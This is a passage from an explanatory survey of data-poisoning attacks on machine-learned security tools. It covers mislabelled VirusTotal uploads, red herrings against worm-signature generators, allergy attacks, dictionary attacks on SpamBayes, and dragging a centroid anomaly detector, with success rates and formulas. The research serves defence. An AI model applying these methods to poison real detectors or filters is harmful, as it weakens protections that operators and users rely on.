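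The stricter threshold, a false positive rate of 0.1%, made a large difference. Five variations still worked against the random forests in 90% and 80% of runs and against the neural network in 60%. Five never worked against the boosted trees, where the attack needed 500 variations to succeed every time. The support vector machine never flagged TikTok, even after training on 1,000 variations. An operator may well want a threshold this strict, since a 1% false positive rate means flagging one benign app in every hundred.

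Deep k-NN, the one defence tested, compares each training example with its k nearest neighbours and removes it if their labels differ. This can catch an isolated wrong label. But the TikTok variations lie close together and all have the same wrong label, so they can match their neighbours and avoid removal. With 100 variations and the looser threshold, the attack still worked in 90% to 100% of runs for every classifier.

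Under the strict threshold, the defence sometimes stopped the attack but also greatly reduced malware detection. For the random forest on maps of function calls, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0%, but the share of malware caught fell from 62.6% to 15.2%. Even without an attack, the defence reduced that classifier's detection rate from 66.8% to 18.5%. Against the neural network, the attack succeeded more often with the defence than without it.

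Lan and colleagues suggest that operators could instead have the learner examine the parts of the app it now ignores. The alteration also invalidates an app's original digital signature, so antivirus companies could use lists of known signatures to recognise untouched copies of some legitimate apps.

### Changing labels in both directions

That attack would be less effective against a learner with broader features, and it works in only one direction, making benign apps look malicious. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove both limits. They are a different team from the one that attacked drift detectors. They altered small parts of Windows programs that antivirus signatures depend on, removing the signs that an engine recognised when the program was malware and adding such signs when it was benign. Most learners summarise much larger parts of the file,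 so their features should change little wherever the alteration is.

The team ran 13 antivirus engines on its own computers. On average, its method changed an engine's verdict from malicious to benign for 91% of the malware tested. The method also changed verdicts from benign to malicious on ten of the 13 engines, for an average of 86% of benign programs.

The team then chose 30 malicious and 30 benign programs as targets. It made up to 100 poisoned near-copies of each, all with the wrong label, and added them to the training data of eight detectors. The detectors used six kinds of features, including raw bytes, program structure and images made from the file. An attack succeeded if the retrained detector misclassified the original program. In one version of the experiment, Microsoft Defender alone supplied the labels. In the other, a file counted as benign only if none of the 13 engines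 flagged it.

| Poisoned files per target | Share of training set, one target | Share of training set, all 60 targets | Average success, Defender labels | Average success, 13-engine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.220% | 64.58% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.404% | 79.79% | 70.42% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.955% | 90.63% | 82.08% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.874% | 94.79% | 83.33% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.711% | 97.92% | 92.08% |

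The paper's abstract reports 92.08% success with a poisoning rate of 0.06% per target. The detectors in that test trained on the poisoned files for all 60 targets at once, so the attacker supplied 3.7% of the training set. The lower figure has some support from separate runs, in which the team attacked one target at a time with a total poisoning rate of 0.06%. The targets were the WannaCry ransomware and a component of Kaspersky's antivirus software. All eight detectors misclassified both, but the team tested only these two targets this way and picked them by hand.

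An operator who checked only overall accuracy would probably not notice the poisoning, because the detectors' average F1 score on clean test files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points.

Yang, Wang and colleagues tested six defences at the highest poisoning rate. Five rank training files by how suspicious they look, for example if the learner's error on them is unusual or they lie far from the rest of their class. The operator then discards the most suspicious 5% of each class. Poisoned files made up less than 4% of each class, so a perfect ranking would have removed them all. With labels from the 13 engines, the best of these defences, which used the learner's errors, lowered the attack's average success rate only from 92.08% to 82.14%. The poisoned files closely resembled ordinary programs, and the rankings mostly missed them.

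The sixth defence splits the training set into five parts, trains a detector on each and combines their votes. This can work well if only a minority of the parts contain the attacker's files. With 100 poisoned files per target, each part would get about 20 on average, and the attack still succeeded 86.38% of the time.

The live test on VirusTotal was much smaller. For 30 altered benign programs, the average number of alarms rose from 0 to 25.9. For 30 altered malicious programs, it fell from 52.4 to 29.4, still far too many for a benign label. Yang, Wang and colleagues estimate that extending the changes to about 70 engines would still alter only a tiny part of each file, but they did not show that this works. The larger experiment's success against malware therefore depends on benign labels that VirusTotal did not give the altered files.

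### Would a trainer use these files?

Both studies assume that someone downloads the altered files and trains on them, but neither followed a file from VirusTotal into a working detector's training set. Comparing the published labelling rules with the number of alarms that altered benign files received on the live service provides a partial check.

| Rule for labelling a file malicious | Android apps, about 13 of 62 engines | Windows programs, about 26 engines |
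|---|---|---|
| At least one engine, as in a data set that Salem and colleagues examined | Passes | Passes |
| At least four, as *MH-1M* recommends | Passes | Passes |
| At least five unrelated products, as in *EMBER2024* | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| At least ten, a cut-off that Yang, Wang and colleagues call common | Usually passes | Passes |
| At least half, as in another data set that Salem and colleagues examined | Fails | Fails |

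The strictest rule would keep out the average altered file in both studies, but it labels ordinary files less accurately. On a set of recent apps that Salem and colleagues labelled by hand, requiring three or four engines to flag an app was more accurate than requiring half of them. *LAMDA* found that a high threshold excludes a substantial portion of potentially malicious apps.

Malware is harder to get into the benign part of a training set. *EMBER2024* labels a file benign only if no engine flags it in a rescan at least 30 days after its first upload. Android researchers typically take benign apps from Google Play, according to Lan and colleagues, so an attacker would first have to get altered malware into the store. On this evidence, getting benign software into the suspicious pool is the more realistic attack. It harms the software's developer and users but does not directly help malware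 escape detection.

Sampling also makes the attack harder. If a trainer downloads one in every 100 uploaded files, an attacker who wants five copies in the training set has to upload about 500. A trainer who removes near-duplicates might keep only one of the copies. Yang, Wang and colleagues recommend limiting the number or training weight of similar files and keeping public uploads separate from trusted collections, but they tested neither measure.

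The attack described by Lan and colleagues targets anyone who treats VirusTotal's combined verdicts as the truth. Developers of commercial products may be less exposed than researchers who rely on public data. Lan and colleagues do not assume that antivirus companies retrain their main engines on VirusTotal uploads.

### Another classifier as the label source

An operator could label training data with a separate classifier instead of VirusTotal. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, May 2026) examines what happens when malware altered to evade one classifier reaches another that labels training data. A fraction τ of the altered files will also evade the second classifier and enter the training set labeled as benign, while the rest will enter correctly labeled as malicious.

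The researchers set τ to values from 0 to 1 instead of running a second classifier. They also varied the share of altered files in the training set from 0.1% to 20%, and tried 99 combinations on each of two collections of Windows malware. After each retraining, they measured how many other altered files evaded the new classifier.

In the collection sorted by malware family, 26.1% of altered files evaded a classifier trained without any of them. When altered files made up 0.5% of the training set and all had the wrong label, evasion rose to 92.8%. The F1 score on ordinary test files was 0.9960 in both cases. This collection contains many similar files, and a classifier trained on it caught only 27.5% of the malware in the other collection, so the exact figures may not hold for other collections. In the more varied collection, 72.9% of altered files already evaded a classifier trained without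 them, and evasion rose further when most of the labels were wrong.

The altered files improved the classifier when nearly all the labels were right. In the first collection, evasion generally fell when τ was 0 or 0.1 and rose when it was 0.2 or more. In the second, the files still helped when τ was 0.2, and at some poisoning rates when it was 0.3. The same files can therefore strengthen or weaken the next version of the classifier, depending on how often they are mislabeled.

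Published tests suggest that τ could fall on either side of that line. Košťál and Jureček report that malware altered by one program evaded the program's target classifier 54% of the time in its developers' tests. The altered files evaded a different classifier 11% of the time and commercial antivirus engines about 2% of the time. At the two lower rates, an independent label source would label most of the attacker's files correctly and probably harden the classifier. But an attacker who can test files against the label source, as anyone can on VirusTotal, may be able to raise τ.

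An average of about 29 VirusTotal engines still flagged the altered malware that Yang, Wang and colleagues uploaded. A file with that many detections would enter the training set as malicious under every rule in the table above except the one that requires half the engines. Training on it might make the attacker's next file easier to catch.

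## Correctly labelled inputs that teach a false rule

Training on correctly labelled malware makes an attacker's next files easier to catch only if they resemble the previous ones. Attackers decide what their files contain, so they can add a feature the attack doesn't need, wait until the classifier learns to look for it, and then leave it out. More careful labelling can't prevent this kind of poisoning, because every label is already correct.

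Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, showed how correctly labelled inputs could teach a false rule to Polygraph, the worm-signature generator they had built. The decoy attack on Polygraph works only if harmless traffic gets into the suspicious pool. An operator can keep it out by running the vulnerable server under close monitoring and recording only the messages that take the server over. This monitoring slows the server too much for everyday use, but it gives reliable labels. *Paragraph* assumes the operator has done this, so every sample in the suspicious pool is a real copy of the worm.

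### Tokens that later copies leave out

Polygraph's simplest signature is a list of all the tokens (here, strings of bytes) that the worm samples in the pool have in common. A message matches only if it contains every token on the list. The worm needs some of these tokens to exploit the server, and a good signature would contain only those. However, the learner can't distinguish necessary tokens from unnecessary ones that the worm's author added.

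Newsome and colleagues call the useless tokens red herrings. Suppose a worm needs tokens A and B, and its author adds X to every copy. Polygraph then generates a signature that requires A, B and X together. When the author stops including X, the signature misses every new copy. Polygraph can correct the signature as soon as it receives one copy without X, so the author starts with several hundred red herrings and drops one each time a new signature comes out.

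To do this, the worm has to detect when the operator has released a new signature. In a simpler version, each copy includes each red herring with a fixed probability p. Let α be the number of red herrings and s the number of worm samples in the suspicious pool. The expected false negative rate F, the share of new copies that the signature misses, can be derived in four steps.

1. A red herring gets into the signature only if all s samples contain it, which has probability pˢ.
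2. On average, the signature therefore contains αpˢ red herrings.
3. A new copy matches only if it contains all of these, which has probability p^(αpˢ).
4. The signature misses all other copies, so F = 1 − p^(αpˢ).

With α = 400 and p = 0.995, about 380 red herrings are still in the signature after 10 samples. A new copy has only about a 15% chance of containing all 380, so the signature misses about 85% of copies. After 500 samples, about 33 red herrings remain, and the signature misses about 15% of copies.

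Step 3 uses the average number of red herrings in place of the actual number, so the formula is an approximation. An exact calculation gives 1 − (1 − pˢ(1 − p))^α, which differs by less than a tenth of a percentage point in both examples.

The choice of p determines whether the signature fails badly for a short time or moderately for a long time. The table applies the formula to 400 red herrings.

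| Probability p | After 10 samples | After 100 | After 500 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | nearly 100% missed | 0.1% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 0.995 | 85% | 70% | 15% | 1% |
| 0.999 | 33% | 30% | 22% | 14% |

The value of p that does the most damage after s samples is e^(−1/s), or about 0.995 for 200 samples. F is then 1 − e^(−α/(es)), so an author who doubles the number of red herrings can keep the same miss rate for twice as many samples.

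Newsome and colleagues checked the formula with a real exploit for the ATPhttpd web server. The exploit already needed 800 bytes of padding to overflow a buffer. They replaced the padding with 400 two-byte red herrings, so the attack didn't lengthen the worm. They trained Polygraph on s copies and tested each signature on 1,000 new copies. The measured miss rates agreed with the formula.

Polygraph sorts its samples into groups before it generates signatures, which helps it cope with noise but not with red herrings. If all copies of the worm end up in one group, the signature is the same as it would be without grouping. If they are split across several groups, the copies within each group share more red herrings than the full set does, so the signatures become even more specific.

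The poisoning rate cannot be used to detect this attack, because the attacker writes 100% of the samples in the suspicious pool, just as any worm's author does.

### What the delay costs

Newsome and colleagues then simulated an outbreak among one million vulnerable hosts, in an internet of about 4.3 billion addresses. The learner monitored 1,000 addresses and the worm chose its targets at random, so on average the worm made about 4.3 million scans for each one that reached the learner. Unless a signature blocked them, those scans would infect about 0.1% of the remaining vulnerable hosts.

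Without red herrings, Polygraph was assumed to need five samples to produce a correct signature, and by then the worm had infected 4,990 hosts, or 0.5%. When the worm dropped 400 red herrings one at a time, Polygraph needed 400 samples, and the worm infected 330,000 hosts, or 33%. The random version, with p = 0.999, infected 305,000 hosts because the misses continued for so long, even though the miss rate never went much above a third.

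Several assumptions favour the defender. The learner recognises every copy that reaches it, and each new signature protects every host immediately. If an update took one minute, a worm that dropped its red herrings one by one would face no effective signature for at least 400 minutes. The simulated worm also wastes scans on hosts it has already infected. A better-coordinated worm could scan each address once and leave those most likely to be monitored until last.

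However, the signature is the only defence in the model. Nobody patches a server or disconnects a network as the worm spreads. The 33% is therefore a poor forecast for a real outbreak, but comparing it with 0.5% gives a fair idea of how much damage a slow learner can allow when infection is fast.

### Learners that red herrings don't fool

The attack's success depends heavily on how the learner uses the tokens it finds. Hamsa, a later signature generator, stops adding tokens once the signature matches few enough innocent messages. Against 400 red herrings with p = 0.995, it missed 5% of copies after 100 samples, compared with 70% for Polygraph. Newsome and colleagues found that an attacker can still slow Hamsa down by also injecting n noise samples into the suspicious pool. These samples can make Hamsa rank some red herrings above others, and the attacker can then force up to n rounds of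 learning by dropping the red herrings in order.

Polygraph's scoring signature resists red herrings too. It divides each token's frequency in the suspicious pool by its frequency in innocent traffic, then multiplies the ratios for the tokens in a message to get the message's score. Polygraph sets the threshold so that no more than a chosen percentage of innocent messages score above it. Red herrings raise the worm's score but don't change the threshold, so a later copy without them can still score high enough to match.

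This protection depends on how Polygraph sets the threshold. An operator who wanted as few false positives as possible might instead set it just below the score of the lowest-scoring known worm. Red herrings would then raise the threshold along with the worm's score, and a copy that left one out would fall below it.

### Making innocent traffic look worse than the worm

Newsome and colleagues proposed the correlated outlier attack against the scoring signature. The attacker adds tokens to the worm that do occur in legitimate traffic. Suppose ten tokens appear together in one kind of legitimate request, which makes up 5% of all legitimate requests, and rarely appear elsewhere. The attacker puts three of the ten, chosen at random, into each copy of the worm. Each token then occurs in 30% of worm samples and 5% of legitimate requests, so its ratio is 6.

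A copy of the worm gets 6³ from these tokens, multiplied by whatever its necessary tokens contribute. A legitimate request with all ten gets 6¹⁰, so it scores at least as high as the worm unless the worm's necessary tokens contribute more than 6⁷, or about 280,000. That would require the necessary tokens to appear together in fewer than one in 280,000 innocent requests.

When the attack works, no threshold can catch the worm without also blocking that kind of request. More samples don't help, because new copies of the worm contain the ten tokens at the same rate. Red herrings only delay a correct signature, but this attack can prevent one for as long as the worm keeps using the tokens.

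Attackers can't see the innocent traffic on which the learner trains, so they have to guess which tokens are common enough in it. They can make chosen tokens more common by sending harmless messages that contain them. Polygraph takes its innocent traffic from an old recording, made before a worm's author probably knew which vulnerability to exploit. But the author can choose the tokens and send the messages before finding a vulnerability, then wait until a recording that contains them is old enough to be used. Because the planted messages really are harmless, labelling them correctly puts them in the innocent training traffic, as the attacker intended.

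Newsome and colleagues calculated when the correlated outlier attack would succeed but, as Nelson and colleagues later pointed out, did not test it against a real system. They also suggested that spammers could use a similar method, for example by adding phrases from job offers to spam. A filter that learned from such spam might block a real job offer, and a user who foresaw this might hesitate to report the spam.

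### Allergy attacks

Some attackers want to block legitimate traffic rather than protect a worm. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, described how to turn a signature generator against the network it protects. They called this an allergy attack because the defence reacts to something harmless.

Barreno and colleagues explain how this attack works on Autograph, another signature generator. Autograph first identifies machines that behave as if infected by a worm, mainly those that scan the network. It then looks for patterns in what those machines send and writes rules to block traffic that matches. The attacker scans the network from one machine until Autograph marks it as infected, then uses that machine to send packets that imitate requests to a particular website or service. The rule Autograph writes from these packets also blocks real requests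 to that website or service.

This counts as correct-label poisoning only if the label describes the sending machine, which Autograph correctly identifies as hostile. The packets would do no harm if anyone else sent them. Better detection of hostile machines wouldn't help, because the attacker wants Autograph to detect this one.

An obvious defence is to test each new rule on a corpus, a stored collection of normal traffic, and discard any rule that would block too much of it. *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (Chung and Mok, 2007) presented two attacks that this check can't stop if normal traffic has certain common characteristics. This contradicted some researchers' suggestion that allergy attacks succeed only when the operator skips the check. In analysis and experiments with Polygraph and Hamsa, the two attacks blocked between 10% and 100% of web requests to CNN, Amazon or Google.

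A corpus of recorded legitimate traffic can fail to expose a false rule for at least two reasons. It can't contain legitimate traffic that first appears after the recording, such as requests for tomorrow's news stories. And if the test allows a rule to match a small share of the corpus, an attacker can target requests that are rare but important to the people who make them.

Updating the corpus more often would help with new traffic, but it would also give attackers more chances to plant messages in it. Newsome and colleagues note that an old recording may lack content that is common today, while a recent one may contain the attack itself. The corpus test is still worth running because it can catch a rule that would block a large part of ordinary traffic, but it can't show that a rule is safe for traffic outside the corpus.

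### A dictionary in the training set

Spam filters are easier to attack in this way because the attacker only has to send spam, rather than make a machine look infected. In the dictionary attack by Nelson and colleagues, SpamBayes learned from correctly labelled spam to treat ordinary words as signs of spam.

SpamBayes starts by giving each word a raw score,

a / (a + b),

where a is the share of spam messages that contain the word and b is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. It then adjusts scores based on few messages towards a default value. For each message, it combines up to 150 of the scores that lie furthest from 0.5. Its two thresholds are 0.15 and 0.9 by default.

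This scoring method explains how so few messages can do so much damage. In the table's example, the attacker adds 101 messages, each containing every word in the table, to a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. The table gives the scores before the adjustment.

| Messages containing the word before the attack | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 legitimate, 200 spam | 0.09 | 0.13 |
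| 200 legitimate, 20 spam | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 10 legitimate, 1 spam | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The attack hardly affects very common words, but it reverses what rare words indicate to the filter. These include many of the names and technical terms a filter might use to recognise someone's genuine mail.

Nelson and colleagues also showed that adding more words never weakens the attack against this kind of filter, because adding a word to an attack message does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should therefore include every possible word, while one who knows exactly which message to block needs only the words in that message.

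The experiments trained SpamBayes on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189 built around mail from the energy company Enron. They compared three word lists. The first was an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and the second was the 90,000 most frequent words in posts to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The third simulated an ideal attack with every possible word.

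With 101 attack messages, 1% of the training set, the Usenet list caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The dictionary did less damage because it lacked the slang and common misspellings people use in email. The ideal attack quickly made the filter mark all legitimate mail as spam. All three attacks barely changed how the filter classified actual spam.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a focused attack, in which the attacker tries to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid. They chose 20 legitimate emails as targets and added 300 attack messages to a clean training set of 5,000. When the attacker correctly guessed 30% of the target's words, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed correctly, it misclassified the target 32% of the time.

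The focused attack needs more messages relative to the training set, but each can be short, and most other mail is unaffected, so the operator may never notice it. The dictionary attack is much more conspicuous because each message contains tens of thousands of words. Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker could adjust the messages to avoid a check on their size or word choice, but they didn't test this.

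### How blocked mail lets spam through

A spammer can benefit indirectly by making a filter block legitimate mail. Someone who receives 50 legitimate messages a day and finds that the filter misclassifies 18 of them will probably start reading the spam folder or switch the filter off. Nelson and colleagues point out that this person sees more spam in either case.

An operator could keep the filter on and raise its threshold instead. Nelson and colleagues tested an automatic version of this by training SpamBayes on half of the poisoned training set and using the other half to choose new thresholds. They hoped the new thresholds would still separate spam from legitimate mail, because the dictionary attack raises the scores of both.

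With the new thresholds, the filter never marked legitimate mail as spam, and it marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attacker had supplied only 1% of the training messages. Some email programs put unsure messages in the inbox, so for their users the filter would have stopped working. Others put them in a separate folder, where users would have had to look for legitimate mail among nearly all their spam.

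Polygraph raises the threshold automatically. Suppose the operator allows at most 1% false positives, and a correlated outlier attack makes 5% of innocent requests score higher than the worm. To stay within the limit, Polygraph has to set the threshold above the worm's score. The signature then blocks few innocent requests but misses every copy of the worm. Newsome and colleagues expected most sites to do the same by hand, because few could tolerate a substantial false positive rate.

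It is less clear whether spammers would find the dictionary attack worthwhile, because the spammer who gets a filter switched off puts in all the effort while every other spammer benefits too. Someone who wants to block a competitor's mail has a more direct reason to poison the filter and can use the focused attack, which attracts less attention.

An operator can reduce the damage by rejecting training messages that make the filter worse, a defence Nelson and colleagues also tried. Without such a check, leaving the threshold alone lets the attacker keep blocking legitimate mail, while raising it lets more spam through.

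### How fast any learner could recover

Polygraph's simplest signature was unusually easy to mislead, and a better learner might recover much sooner. To study how much sooner, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved lower bounds on the number of mistakes that an attacker can force even the best possible learner to make, in *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries*.

In one model of this attack, a message is malicious if it contains all of n particular tokens. The attacker surrounds each of these with useless tokens that look equally plausible to the learner. This leaves r candidates for each real token and rⁿ possible signatures. The learner classifies messages one at a time and sees the correct label after each one.

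An attacker can send a message that contains half of the candidates for one token and all the candidates for the others. The message is malicious only if the real token is in the included half. A deterministic learner's answer is predictable, so the attacker can arrange for it to be wrong. After the mistake, half of the candidates for that token remain. Reducing r candidates to one takes about log₂ r mistakes, so identifying all n tokens takes about n log₂ r mistakes.

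The bounds are much higher for a learner that must avoid one kind of error completely. The table compares the bounds for a signature of five real tokens hidden among 400 useless ones, or 80 for each real token. Here n = 5 and r = 81.

| Learner | Mistakes an attacker can force | With 400 useless tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Any deterministic learner | n log₂ r | about 32 |
| Any randomised learner | ½ n log₂ r on average | about 16 |
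| One that may have no false positives | n(r − 1) false negatives | 400 |
| One that may have no false negatives | rⁿ − 1 false positives | about 3.5 billion |

A learner that isn't allowed any false positives can't drop a token from its signature until it has seen an attack without that token. Polygraph's simplest signature follows this rule, so an attacker can make it miss one attack for each useless token, or red herring. In the simulated outbreak, it therefore took 400 samples to eliminate 400 red herrings. A learner that was allowed some false positives could test its guesses and eliminate many tokens at once.

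An algorithm called Winnow comes close to the lower bound. It gives each token a weight, and whenever it misclassifies a message, it multiplies or divides the weights of that message's tokens. Venkataraman and colleagues give it an upper bound of n(log r + log n) mistakes, or about 43 in this example. The number of mistakes depends heavily on the algorithm. Kivinen, Warmuth and Auer (1997), in *The Perceptron algorithm versus Winnow*, studied a closely related problem in which only k of N variables are relevant. They showed that an adversary can force the Perceptron, another simple learner, to make a number of mistakes proportional to k × N, while Winnow's mistakes grow only with the logarithm of N.

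By the worm simulation's arithmetic, 32 missed samples would correspond to about 3% of vulnerable hosts, compared with 33% for Polygraph. A better learner could therefore prevent most, but not all, of the simulated damage. Newsome and colleagues had themselves recommended that researchers investigate Winnow.

The bounds are lower, and an operator can learn about an attack faster, when malicious messages have little in common with normal traffic. For a deterministic learner that adds up token weights and only has to classify attacks and normal traffic correctly, the bound becomes log_(1/d) r, where d is the largest fraction of the real tokens that appear together in normal messages. With r = 81 candidates per token, that is about 3 mistakes if normal messages contain at most one of the five real tokens, and about 20 if they contain as many as four.

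All of these bounds assume correct labels and an attacker who knows which features the learner uses. They also assume that the real tokens never change, so the learner gains something permanent from each mistake and eventually stops making them. Venkataraman and colleagues note that the learner might never converge if the attacker could change the real tokens as well. A worm's author can't easily change these tokens, because the vulnerability determines them, but a spammer can choose a new product and sales pitch every week.

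### Which results depend on matching tokens

The formula for F applies only to a learner that requires every token its samples share. Hamsa did much better, and Polygraph's own scoring signature was not vulnerable to red herrings. The dictionary attack works because SpamBayes scores each word separately. A classifier that considered word order, such as one built on a language model, might learn to block word lists without blocking letters, because a list of 90,000 words looks nothing like a letter.

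The bounds of Venkataraman and colleagues depend less on the learner, which may use rules of any complexity. They still require that certain tokens define the attack and that the attacker can produce convincing imitations of them. The paper extends the results to other signature generators that use exploit properties the attacker can manipulate. It doesn't show that an attacker could find enough imitations to mislead a classifier with thousands of overlapping features.

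The more general weakness is that the learner relies only on which features occur with attacks, and the attacker chooses many of those features. Some defences avoid this weakness by examining what an attack does. In *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures* (2006), Brumley, Newsome and colleagues analysed the vulnerable program to work out which inputs would exploit it. The resulting signature matches every exploit of the vulnerability, including variants that look quite different from the sample. Red herrings don't influence the signature because they don't affect whether the exploit works.

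Newsome and colleagues also recommended this approach for worms, although it requires the operator to run the vulnerable software. It is harder to apply to spam. A monitor can observe whether an exploit compromises a program, but a spam message only has to persuade its reader, and no particular words are necessary for that.

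## How influence accumulates over successive updates

An attacker can test the classifier after each update and tailor the next inputs to the new version. For example, a spammer who writes a new sales pitch every week can check each week what the filter learned from the last one. The attacker can also split one large change into many small ones, each of which the operator may mistake for ordinary concept drift.

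Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much this helps an attacker against a very simple detector, which summarises normal traffic as a single point and flags anything too far from it. Two published network monitors, PAYL and Anagram, are special cases of this kind of detector.

### Dragging the centre

The detector converts each input into a list of numbers, which it treats as a position in space. It averages the positions of n benign inputs to get a centre c. It accepts a new input that lies within a radius r of c and rejects the rest. Each accepted input then enters the average, so the centre follows the traffic as it changes. Rejected inputs have no effect on the centre.

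Suppose the attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious input A that lies outside the radius. The attacker sends inputs that the detector accepts but that pull the centre towards A. The most effective input lies at the edge of the accepted region, on the line from the centre to A.

If the operator updated the detector only once, these inputs could move the centre by at most r, however many there were, because each one has to lie within r of the original centre. Repeated updates remove this limit because the accepted region moves with the centre, so the attacker can place the next input further out.

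The effort needed to move the centre a distance d depends on how the detector handles old data. If the detector keeps all of it, this effort can be derived in three steps.

1. The detector starts with n clean inputs. When the i-th attack input arrives, the average covers n + i inputs, so the centre moves by r/(n + i).
2. After i attack inputs, the centre has moved by r × (1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i)), which is at most r × ln(1 + i/n).
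3. To move the centre by d, the attacker therefore needs at least n(e^(d/r) − 1) inputs.

If the detector instead averages over a window of fixed size n, each new input replaces old data and the divisor stays at n. Every attack input moves the centre by r/n, so the attacker needs n × d/r inputs. The table gives the number of inputs needed in both cases for n = 1,000.

| Distance to move the centre | Detector keeps all data | Window of 1,000 |
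|---|---|---|
| 0.06 radii | about 62 | 60 |
| 0.18 radii | about 197 | 180 |
| 1 radius | about 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | about 6,390 | 2,000 |
| 5 radii | about 147,000 | 5,000 |

These figures assume that the starting data are clean, that r never changes, and that the attacker always knows exactly where the centre is. Kloft and Laskov thought the last assumption reasonable because an attacker who records traffic to the same application gets roughly the data the detector trains on. The figures also assume that all new traffic comes from the attacker, which is much less realistic.

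The window result applies exactly to a detector that makes room for each new input by subtracting the current average. Discarding a random old input has the same effect on average. Discarding the oldest input, probably the most natural choice, is worse for the operator. Early in the attack the oldest inputs are clean and lie behind the moving centre, so removing them pushes the centre further forward. By direct calculation, the same attack then needs about 2,700 inputs, rather than 5,000, to move the centre five radii.

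Kloft and Laskov also tested a rule that discards whichever old input is most similar to the new one. In simulations, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack inputs, and it moved faster than under the simple average when inputs had many features. They had expected the rule to keep the data diverse and make the attack harder.

### Real attacks start close to the boundary

The difference between 147,000 and 5,000 inputs matters only if the attacker has to move the centre a long way. Kloft and Laskov measured this distance for 20 real exploits against web servers, using 2,950 genuine requests from ten days of traffic at a German research institute. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained and set the radius so that the detector rejected 0.1% of the genuine requests.

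The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary. At those distances the exponential curve is almost a straight line, so keeping all the data increases the number of inputs the attacker needs by less than a tenth. A detector that keeps everything is better protected mainly because n, the number of inputs it has averaged, keeps growing. If it has already averaged 100,000 clean inputs, moving the centre 0.18 radii takes about 19,700 attack inputs.

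In a simulated attack on a detector with a window of 250 requests, the attacker had to replace between 2% and 35% of the window, depending on the exploit. The centre moved at about half the rate that the simple window formula predicts, partly because real requests can't take every position in the feature space. The researchers built approximate attack requests by joining pieces of genuine ones. They suggested hiding these in a type of request whose body the server ignores. The joined requests can get very long, which makes them conspicuous.

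### When genuine traffic pulls the centre back

A working detector also receives genuine inputs, and these pull the centre back towards its original position. Let ν be the attacker's share of the inputs that arrive for training, and let D be how far the centre has moved, measured in radii. An attack input moves the centre forward by 1/n. A genuine input moves it back by D/n on average, since it lies D behind the centre. The two effects balance when

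ν × 1 = (1 − ν) × D, or D = ν / (1 − ν).

Kloft and Laskov proved that, however long the attack lasts, the expected displacement of the centre never exceeds a limit that depends on the attacker's share of the traffic. The limit is about 0.053 radii at a share of 5%, 0.25 radii at 20%, and one full radius at 50%. To move the centre five radii, the attacker would have to supply more than 83% of the traffic.

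For the 20 exploits, the share of traffic the attacker needed to supply ranged from 5.5% to 15.2% in theory. The researchers simulated attacks with the nearest and the furthest exploit, and the results fitted the formula well. The furthest exploit, which needed 15.2%, succeeded when the attacker supplied 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%. The nearest, which needed 5.5%, succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5%.

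The limit protects busy sites far better than quiet ones. An attacker who sends 15.2% of requests sends about 18 for every 100 genuine ones. That is 180 a day on a server with 1,000 genuine daily requests, which anyone can send, but 1.8 million a day on a server with ten million.

The formula assumes that the detector accepts every genuine input. In practice, as the centre moves, some genuine inputs fall outside the radius. The detector rejects them, so they stop pulling the centre back and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore considered an operator who limits the false positive rate to α. If the detector rejects more than this share of genuine inputs, the operator restores a safe earlier state. The expected displacement then stays below

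(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this comes to about 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 for a detector that accepts all genuine inputs. The cap on false positives stops the attacker from escaping the earlier limit by pushing genuine traffic out, but it doesn't reduce the attacker's influence below that limit. In Kloft and Laskov's tests, a cap of 0.5% was high enough to avoid disrupting normal operation. Because the cap depends on a reliable estimate of the false positive rate, they suggest holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, until the estimate is good enough.

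Both limits also assume that genuine traffic stays centred where it was at the start. Operators update their detectors because genuine traffic drifts. If it happens to drift towards the exploit, it moves the detector's centre some of the way there, and an attacker who can wait will need a smaller share of the traffic.

Normal drift in traffic also makes the attack harder to detect. Suppose an operator with a window of 1,000 inputs checks every update and investigates if the centre has moved by more than 0.05 radii. An attacker who adds 20 inputs per update moves it by at most 0.02 radii each time. Nine such updates would move it by 0.18 radii if genuine traffic didn't pull it back, and none would trigger an investigation. Comparing each new centre with the original would reveal the total movement, but it would also trigger investigations whenever normal traffic had moved the centre that far.

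### Which inputs matter most

In the centroid detector, attack inputs help the attacker most just before the malicious input arrives. The best timing is different for classifiers that learn less from each successive input. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, tested this with a linear classifier, which chooses between two labels using a weighted sum of the input's features.

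The classifier adjusts its weights after every labelled example. If w_t is the list of weights at step t, the next list is

w_(t+1) = w_t − η_t × g_t,

where g_t is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error on the current example grows fastest. Here g_t also includes a term that keeps the weights small. The learning rate η_t sets the size of the step. Wang and Chaudhuri compared a constant rate, a rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t and a rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. By the hundredth example, the second has fallen to a tenth of its first value and the third to a hundredth.

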